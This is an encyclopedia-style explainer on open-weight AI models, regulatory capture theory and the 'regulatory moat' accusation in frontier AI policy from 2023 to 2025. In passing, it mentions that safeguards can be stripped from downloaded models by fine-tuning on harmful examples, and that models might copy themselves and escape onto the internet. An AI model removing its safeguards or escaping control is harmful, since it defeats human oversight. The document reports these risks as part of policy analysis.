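# Open-weight AI models and the "regulatory moat" accusation in the debate over frontier AI regulation

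## What do open weights, moats and regulatory capture mean?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners, and customers can use it only as a service. Since 2023, critics have accused large AI companies of promoting fears of catastrophe to obtain rules that would restrict open-weight models and smaller rivals. The companies and many independent researchers reply that the dangers are real and that the rules they support exempt small developers. People on both sides borrow terms from machine learning, law and economics and use them loosely.

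### Weights and what their holder can do

Modern AI models are neural networks, made of layers of small, connected processing units. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Developers feed the network text, images or other data, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to improve the output. The weights hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, places them at the centre of the debate on openness.

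Good weights are expensive to produce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, to suit it to particular tasks and to make it refuse harmful requests. The finished weights are a set of computer files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

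Anyone who has those files can run the model on their own machines or a rented cloud server without sending data to its developer, though the largest models need more hardware than most people own. They can study how the model works, test it for flaws, and retrain it for uses such as legal drafting or a language that the big companies neglect. They can also stop it from refusing harmful requests, by deleting protective code or fine-tuning it on harmful examples. The downloaded copy will still work if the developer raises its prices, withdraws the model or goes bankrupt.

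### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Most downloadable models are not open source, though many people call them that. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, quotes the definition from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard meaning of the term. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Most open-weight developers publish neither their training data nor their training code. Meta released its Llama models with code for running them but not for training them, under a licence that restricts what users may do. The BigScience research project released the data and code for its BLOOM model as well as the weights, but BLOOM's licence also limits use. Some critics call looser claims of openness "open washing".

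The distinction between open weights and open source matters less to the safety argument than to software purists, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, whether or not the training data is public. It matters a good deal in law, where an exemption for "open source" may or may not cover a model whose weights are merely downloadable.

Closed models also vary in how much access they give users. Midjourney, an image generator, is available only through its own application. Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to its Claude models, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5. In all these cases the weights never leave the servers. Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available general-purpose models in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, on the website of the OECD, an organisation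 of mostly rich countries.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

Every request to a closed model passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can log or block requests, suspend accounts, and fix flaws in the model for all users at once. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this for copies running on machines it doesn't control. It can release a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

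Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Developers also cannot monitor models running on private computers, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the growing number of modified and reshared models makes their spread and effects hard to follow. Researchers are working on identifying marks inside the weights and on methods for telling whether one model descends from another, but no such marks yet reliably survive modification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore emphasizes measures taken before release, including tests in which researchers deliberately retrain a model to do harm.

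Even when a model's weights are private, other developers can copy some of its abilities through distillation. They send the stronger "teacher" model many questions and fine-tune a "student" model to imitate its answers. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, starting from a student that already had its basic training. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the best performance higher, but it helps followers catch up cheaply.

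### Frontier models, compute thresholds and licences

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Lawmakers need a criterion that a company can check in advance, and many have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP that triggers a legal rule.

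The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *California SB 53* (2025) applies the term "frontier model" only to models above 10^26 FLOP, and it counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total.

The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, finishing that many would take about 40 million years. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Reaching 10^25 in a year would take about 1,000 such chips, and reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000. Real training runs fall well short of that speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, assumes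 15 to 35% of the rated maximum in its cost estimates for some Chinese developers. At those rates, a training run would need roughly three to seven times as many chips.

OpenAI's GPT-4 became the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. A large open-weight model can therefore exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

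Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators examine, with closer tests determining the safeguards. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. But Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and a threshold may miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with the 33 that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025.

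The duties a law imposes above a compute threshold matter as much as the threshold itself. A law may require a developer to notify an agency, publish a safety plan or test the model. Licensing is stricter, because it forbids developing or releasing a model without government approval. This differs from a software licence, which sets the terms on which users may copy a model. Neither the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 requires government approval, but some proposed international treaties would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals, four of which name compute thresholds. Their thresholds for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and their thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring start as low as 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European figure.

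### Moats

A moat, in business language, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. An AI developer might have several:

- Compute and capital: few companies can pay for the chips and electricity of a frontier training run.
- Data: a developer may hold text, recordings or user feedback that others cannot get.
- Talent: the people who know how to train the best models are scarce.
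- Distribution: the owner of a popular phone, search engine or office program can put its model in front of users at little cost.
- Switching costs: a customer who has built software around one model must spend time and money to move to another.
- Regulation: the law may impose duties that rivals find harder to meet.

A regulatory moat is a competitive advantage that comes from regulation. Open weights weaken several other kinds of moat, because anyone who downloads a model gets the product of another company's chips, data and staff without having to assemble them. A developer that sells access to a closed model therefore has a commercial reason to dislike good free ones, whatever it believes about their safety. That motive is weak evidence that the developer acts on it. How long the technical advantages last in practice is a separate question.

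### Regulation as something companies want

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes regulation to serve itself and not the public. The usual reference is *The theory of economic regulation* by the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971), which argues that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Producers organise better than consumers because there are fewer of them and each has more at stake. ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson.

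Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek government rules that control entry. He argued that an industry would prefer such rules to cash because a subsidy would attract many newcomers who would share it, while entry controls would keep them out. His example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted one new major airline since its creation in 1938. Licensing AI models would also control entry.

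Stigler's most detailed case concerned railways and lorries. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let lorries carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains. When he compared weight limits across the states, he found that they were looser where farmers owned more lorries and where railways carried goods over longer distances, on which lorries competed less. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, which suggests that the public interest in preventing road damage had some influence too.

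The largest firms also don't always get what they want. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. A later assessment in ProMarket criticises his famous sentence as an overclaim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules that improve health or safety on balance can still hurt competition. For example, proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear that cost more easily than a small innovator.

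Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company gains from a costly rule. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can sell more or charge more. It profits, even if its own costs go up, as long as the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost. If a rule adds $3 to the rivals' cost of each unit, and the price rises by $2 and the dominant firm's own cost by $1, the dominant firm earns an extra dollar on every unit. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately and works even if the rivals survive, unlike selling below cost to ruin them. Salop and Scheffman listed mandatory product standards and other government regulation as possible ways to do it.

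These conditions are hard to meet. If customers respond to a small price increase by leaving, the price barely rises and the strategy fails. A rule that exempts the rivals does not raise their costs. Hviid and Olczak also note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the model concerns costs that grow with output. Much of the expense of complying with an AI law, such as writing a safety plan, is instead fixed. Fixed costs hurt small firms mainly by driving them out or discouraging them from starting.

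The economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to welcome his attacks on wasteful ones, but he met company representatives who feared he might succeed. Yandle (1983), by then running the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support them because they profit when their legal competitors close for a day.

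The bootleggers and Baptists need not conspire or even speak to each other, and the bootleggers' profit does not make the Baptists insincere or wrong about drink. In AI, a company could likewise gain from a safety rule that independent researchers support for good reasons. One company may even play both roles. Evidence that a developer would profit from a rule therefore does not settle whether the danger is real, and even if it is, the rule may be badly designed.

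Existential risk from AI, the gravest danger in this debate, is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. People most often have in mind loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and humans have no clear way to regain it. Legislators usually set a much lower threshold. SB 53, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" by single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property.

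## How did the accusation start in 2023?

The accusation took shape over about eight months. In March 2023 the weights of a Meta model leaked, and hobbyists were soon improving it for a few hundred dollars each time. In a memo that became public in May, a Google engineer warned that free models would overtake the big companies. Twelve days later, the head of OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI. By November, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, prominent researchers were openly accusing the leading laboratories of regulatory capture.

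### The LLaMA leak

Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology company had lost control of a private model in this way before. Meta sent a takedown request to the code-hosting site GitHub, and the repository it targeted went offline, but the weights were already spreading through file-sharing networks.

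The leak mattered because LLaMA equalled or beat much larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, in benchmark tests. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described it as the most powerful language model that the public could download. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because ordinary people still had little access to the model while every malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

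People were already drawing opposite lessons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that each additional model in circulation made it more likely that someone would find a dangerous ability in one of them, which was why "a lot of governance/policy conversations trend towards control", both of models and of the computers that train them. He also thought Meta had a commercial motive for openness, because it helped the company stand out from its competitors. *Runaway LLaMA*, a comment from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledged the risk of spam, scams and propaganda but concluded that openness did more good than restricted release.

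### "We have no moat"

In early April, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated a memo inside the company about what had happened since the leak. Fortune (2023) later named him as the author. An anonymous person shared the memo on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau argued that while Google and OpenAI had been watching each other, "a third faction has been quietly eating our lunch". He meant open source, a term he used loosely for any model that people could download and modify. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion weights.

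Sernau's technical case relied mainly on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in a model. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a correction to add to them. The weights in one part of a model form a grid, or matrix, and the correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can instead train one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer. Their product has the same dimensions as the original matrix. Thinner matrices reduce the count further, and Sernau put the maximum reduction at several thousand times.

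Corrections can also be added on top of one another, so one person can train a model to follow instructions and another can add skill at dialogue without anyone paying for the original training again. Because a correction is a separate file, people could share theirs without passing on Meta's weights. They could also round each weight from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the smallest LLaMA from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5, small enough to fit on a laptop.

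Sernau attached a timeline to show how fast this had gone.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | LLaMA's weights leak | |
| 12 March | A programmer runs LLaMA, very slowly, on a hobbyist computer | One Raspberry Pi |
| 13 March | Stanford researchers release Alpaca, a LLaMA that follows instructions; another programmer repeats the training with LoRA | Hours on one gaming graphics card |
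| 18 March | LLaMA runs at a practical speed on a laptop | One MacBook |
| 19 March | Vicuna, another LLaMA variant, reaches "parity" with Google's Bard when GPT-4 acts as judge | $300 |
| 3 April | In more than half of comparisons, users prefer the Koala model to ChatGPT or have no preference | $100 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant wins 48.3% of human preferences against ChatGPT's 51.7% | |

He concluded from this that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good, and that small models that people could improve within a day would beat giant ones that took months to retrain.

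The timeline is better evidence about the cost of adapting a model than about the cost of making one. Most of these projects began with weights that Meta had paid to train, and several used ChatGPT's answers as training data. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect". He also saw Meta as the clear winner, since volunteers around the world were improving its design for free. If somebody still had to pay for the next base model, the companies that could afford it might keep an advantage.

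The memo was also only one engineer's opinion. Patel and Ahmad said so in their preface and added that they disagreed with it. In an interview with The Verge that TechYes reproduced, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought the memo was real but its conclusions were wrong. Its prediction had yet to be tested in 2023, but the memo was more useful to critics of the industry as a document from inside Google that seemed to explain why a large AI company would want open models gone. Sernau did not draw that conclusion or mention regulation. He advised Google to cooperate with the open-source community and publish the weights of some small models of its own.

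### Altman asks for a licensing agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman first proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also proposed that models pass safety tests before deployment, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and that outside experts audit the results.

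In the same hearing, Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to draw the line, but he preferred to draw it by capability, for example at models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman named burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He added that start-ups and open-source projects would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model could also do great harm.

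These exemptions seriously weaken the claim that Altman asked the Senate to outlaw his smaller competitors. But they would have protected open models only below a capability threshold. A developer who wanted to publish the weights of a more capable model would have needed a licence, and Altman did not explain whether an agency could ever grant one for weights that nobody can take back once they are published.

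Participants in the hearing raised the subject of regulatory capture themselves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also wanted safety reviews and a new agency, warned the senators of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. The other corporate witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, resisted creating a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration, Altman replied that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also made the companies easier to watch. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, said that Altman's fears were visibly sincere.

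The written version was softer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold, and registration is a much lighter duty than licensing. He also wrote that OpenAI offers its strongest models only as services, partly to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI therefore had a stated commercial reason, separate from safety, for keeping weights private.

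A week after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues proposed a longer-term plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would have the power to inspect, audit and restrict any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing resources. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would not need licences or audits. When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) described his message as "worlds away" from that of 2023.

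### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

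The same day, Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had questioned the Center's funding and wondered whether the campaign was connected with executives' calls for regulation. The article added that social media companies such as Facebook had also asked for regulation and so gained a say in how it was written. In March, the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had suggested a simpler motive, which was that describing a product as terrifyingly powerful is good marketing. A company with that motive could exaggerate the danger without wanting licensing or any other law, and without harming open models.

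The list of signatories fits neither theory well. Bengio and many others were academics, and Hinton had left Google that spring, saying he wanted to be free to talk about the dangers. Few executives of the biggest technology companies signed, which would be odd if those companies as a group had been promoting fear of extinction. Microsoft's chief technology officer did sign, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had said as early as 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. The signatories also didn't ask for any particular rule. Critics linked the statement to Altman's request for a licensing agency because it came out two weeks after he made the request.

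### The proposal on paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) followed in July with a detailed plan, arguing that the most capable models needed their own regulation. Three of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and others among the 24 authors came from Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The paper included a notice that being listed as an author did not mean that the person or their employer endorsed every claim. Still, anyone looking for a written statement of what the laboratories wanted could now quote it.

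Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for special treatment: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, safeguards on a model in use are hard to make reliable, and models spread quickly. As evidence of quick spread, they cited LLaMA, whose weights leaked after about a week, and Alpaca, whose makers had spent less than $600 on imitating ChatGPT. They also cited research finding that such imitations fell short of the original, which counts against Sernau's timeline. Their proposed regime had three parts: safety standards written by experts from several sectors, registration and reporting requirements to let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards.

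"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) described licensing as the strictest of several enforcement options. Developers might need a licence only for wide deployment, or also for development, on the grounds that thieves can steal a model before release. But the paper described licensing as justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said that applying such measures to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

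They were cautious about open release but not hostile to it. They used "open-source" for any model that a developer makes freely available online, even under a restrictive licence, so the term covered open-weight models. They wrote that releasing models this way could be "an important public good" because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models. For frontier models, though, they thought it might be prudent to hold back dangerous capabilities until developers could show that release was safe.

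Some of the paper's less prominent suggestions would have affected open-weight developers more than licensing would. One was that developers should be able to withdraw a deployed model at short notice, which nobody can do once the weights are published. Another concerned the compute threshold, for which the paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Someone could download a model trained with slightly less compute and train it further until it crossed the threshold. To prevent this, Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute, which would be 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP in their example. These requirements would apply only to open releases.

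The authors warned that a licensing regime could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may drift towards industry's views. Among other remedies, they proposed subsidies for small developers' compliance costs, better-qualified regulators, a waiting period before officials could take jobs in the industry, and action against abuses of market dominance. People employed by the leading laboratories had therefore described the problem of regulatory capture in print months before the best-known accusations. An accuser could answer that describing a problem does not prevent it, and that companies could support licensing without the remedies.

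### The charge and the replies

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, had already made the accusation in June. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI. The Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI might destroy humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and open source. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want in such alliances.

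Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In September he argued before the Senate intelligence committee for the free exchange of "open source code, and trained models", as NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* records. On 29 October, three days before the Bletchley summit, he wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and accused him, Hinton and Bengio of "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun warned in the same post, which DailyAI reproduced, that if those people succeeded, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". *On the importance of Open Source AI*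 (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a later keynote speech in which he repeated the accusation.

Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, went further in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* the next day. LeCun had treated the worried scientists as sincere people whose arguments helped the lobbyists, but Ng said that some large technology companies disliked having open-source rivals and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (quoted in LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). He called the licensing of AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. He did support "thoughtful" regulation, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

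On 31 October Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. LeCun and Ng both signed it, though it was more moderate than either of them. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They warned that hurried regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power and damage competition. Signatories did not have to believe that anyone had invented the danger, and someone who feared AI as much as Hinton did could have signed.

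Hinton replied to Ng on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the risk of extinction, which didn't fit the claim that the fear was a conspiracy of big technology companies. He also thought that Ng and LeCun had misread why companies like safety rules. He recalled the founder of a self-driving car company telling him that complying with such rules reduces legal liability after an accident, which is a self-interested motive but doesn't depend on excluding competitors.

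Bengio responded more on policy than on motive. A week before the summit, he, Hinton and other researchers had published a paper calling for regulation. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* urged governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, and asked regulators to spare small and predictable models needless bureaucracy. Licensing therefore had advocates who had no product to protect and who wanted much the same division between large and small models as Altman did. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, Hassabis denied that DeepMind was trying to achieve regulatory capture.

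The accusers also had commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which gained most from the spread of LLaMA, and Andreessen had invested in start-ups that stricter rules might have burdened. On 5 December, Meta and IBM announced an AI Alliance to promote open development. Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, connected the announcement to a split in the industry over openness. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders on both sides were lobbying for rules that favoured them. Meta would profit from the absence of licences, so if Altman's warnings are discredited because OpenAI would profit from licences, LeCun's reassurances are discredited too.

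### Four claims in one accusation

People who made the accusation in 2023 usually treated four claims as one. The claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

1. The companies gain from barriers to entry. Sernau's memo gives the reason: a good free model takes customers from an expensive closed one. The claim concerns incentives only, and it is weaker if a company's technical lead, brand or computing power already keeps competitors away.

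2. They overstate the danger. Ng asserted this most directly. The signatures of Hinton, Bengio and other academics show that people with little to sell share the companies' fears, but not that the fears are correct. That depends on what AI models can do, and on how much harm open weights add.

3. They ask for rules that restrict open models and small rivals. Altman's testimony supports half of this, since he asked for licences and for exemptions on the same morning. A fair test also has to include what companies request in private and how they respond to actual bills, where an exemption can disappear or a threshold can move.

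4. Such rules would in fact protect them. A costly rule pays off for a dominant firm only under the conditions that Salop and Scheffman set out, and it can fail to meet them even if its sponsors hoped for a moat. It can also create one that nobody asked for, as a duty to recall dangerous models might do to every developer that publishes its weights.

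## What did the laws of 2023 to 2025 require of open models?

No law adopted by the United States, the European Union, California or New York between 2023 and 2025 required government permission to publish a model's weights. California's legislature came closest with SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but the governor vetoed it. The other measures required reports, documents and tests. Such requirements can still cause problems for open-weight developers if they are worded as though the developer controls the model after release.

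### Biden's order and the inquiry into open weights

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day after LeCun's post about regulatory capture. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models that met these criteria were covered even if they had safeguards, so a closed model that refused dangerous requests had no advantage over an open one.

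Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the reporting duty began at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about twelve days, also had to report them. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights, how they guarded them, and the results of red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it). They could then publish the weights. Even an open release as large as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

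The order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public about downloadable weights and report to the president within 270 days. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor open weights for risks and build the capacity to respond, but not to restrict the weights of the models then available. The other options it considered were restricting weights and simply accepting or promoting openness.

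NTIA's reason was a lack of evidence about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that from existing models and other tools. It expressly kept the option of restricting some future classes of model if the risks sufficiently outweighed the benefits. It also acknowledged that, under its own plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released models with the dangerous ability.

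The government had asked directly whether to restrict open-weight models, and its own agency, the NTIA, issued a non-binding report advising against it for the time being. That was an odd result if the leading closed developers, whose products compete with these free models, had captured federal policy by 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct.

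### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act, unlike the American measures, contains an exemption for open models. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still meet the copyright and training-summary duties, which can be awkward for developers that keep their data private.

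The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or impose extra conditions on users above a certain size. Under Meta's Llama licence, companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for separate permission, so a Llama model does not qualify even though anyone else can download it.

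The exemption in Article 53 does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such risk, though its provider may argue otherwise. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. None of these duties prohibits publishing weights, and a provider can do most of the testing beforehand. Following up incidents is much harder when copies run on other people's machines. Protecting weights from theft makes little sense after publication, and signatories to the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 commit to securing a model's weights only until they publish or delete them.

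Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains another company's model becomes a provider in their own right only if they use more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so it doesn't make someone who adapts an open model a provider.

The European Parliament had first wanted stricter rules. Its June 2023 position also applied the main duties to foundation models released under open-source licences. France then became the leading opponent of strict rules for models, with its new national champion, Mistral, in mind. The Paris company, founded that spring, had published the weights of its first model in September, and one of its founding advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. In November, when negotiations were nearly over, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties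 on foundation models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. In December, the negotiators agreed on two levels of binding rules and the open-source exemption.

It is hard to establish how much Mistral shaped the compromise, because negotiators had discussed separate levels before the three governments objected. Still, the company pushed for lighter rules on models, the opposite of what the regulatory-moat accusation would lead one to expect from an AI developer seeking influence. Mistral also did not remain purely an open-weight company. In February 2024 it launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, as a closed service and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

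The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, that could mean only taking down the provider's own download page.

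### SB 1047 and the ban on dangerous releases

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 9, and it went to the governor at the end of August (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The final text would have applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation. If cheaper chips had cut the cost of a training run above 10^26 FLOP to $60 million, the law would not have covered the model.

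Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's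 training compute cost, and up to 30% for later violations.

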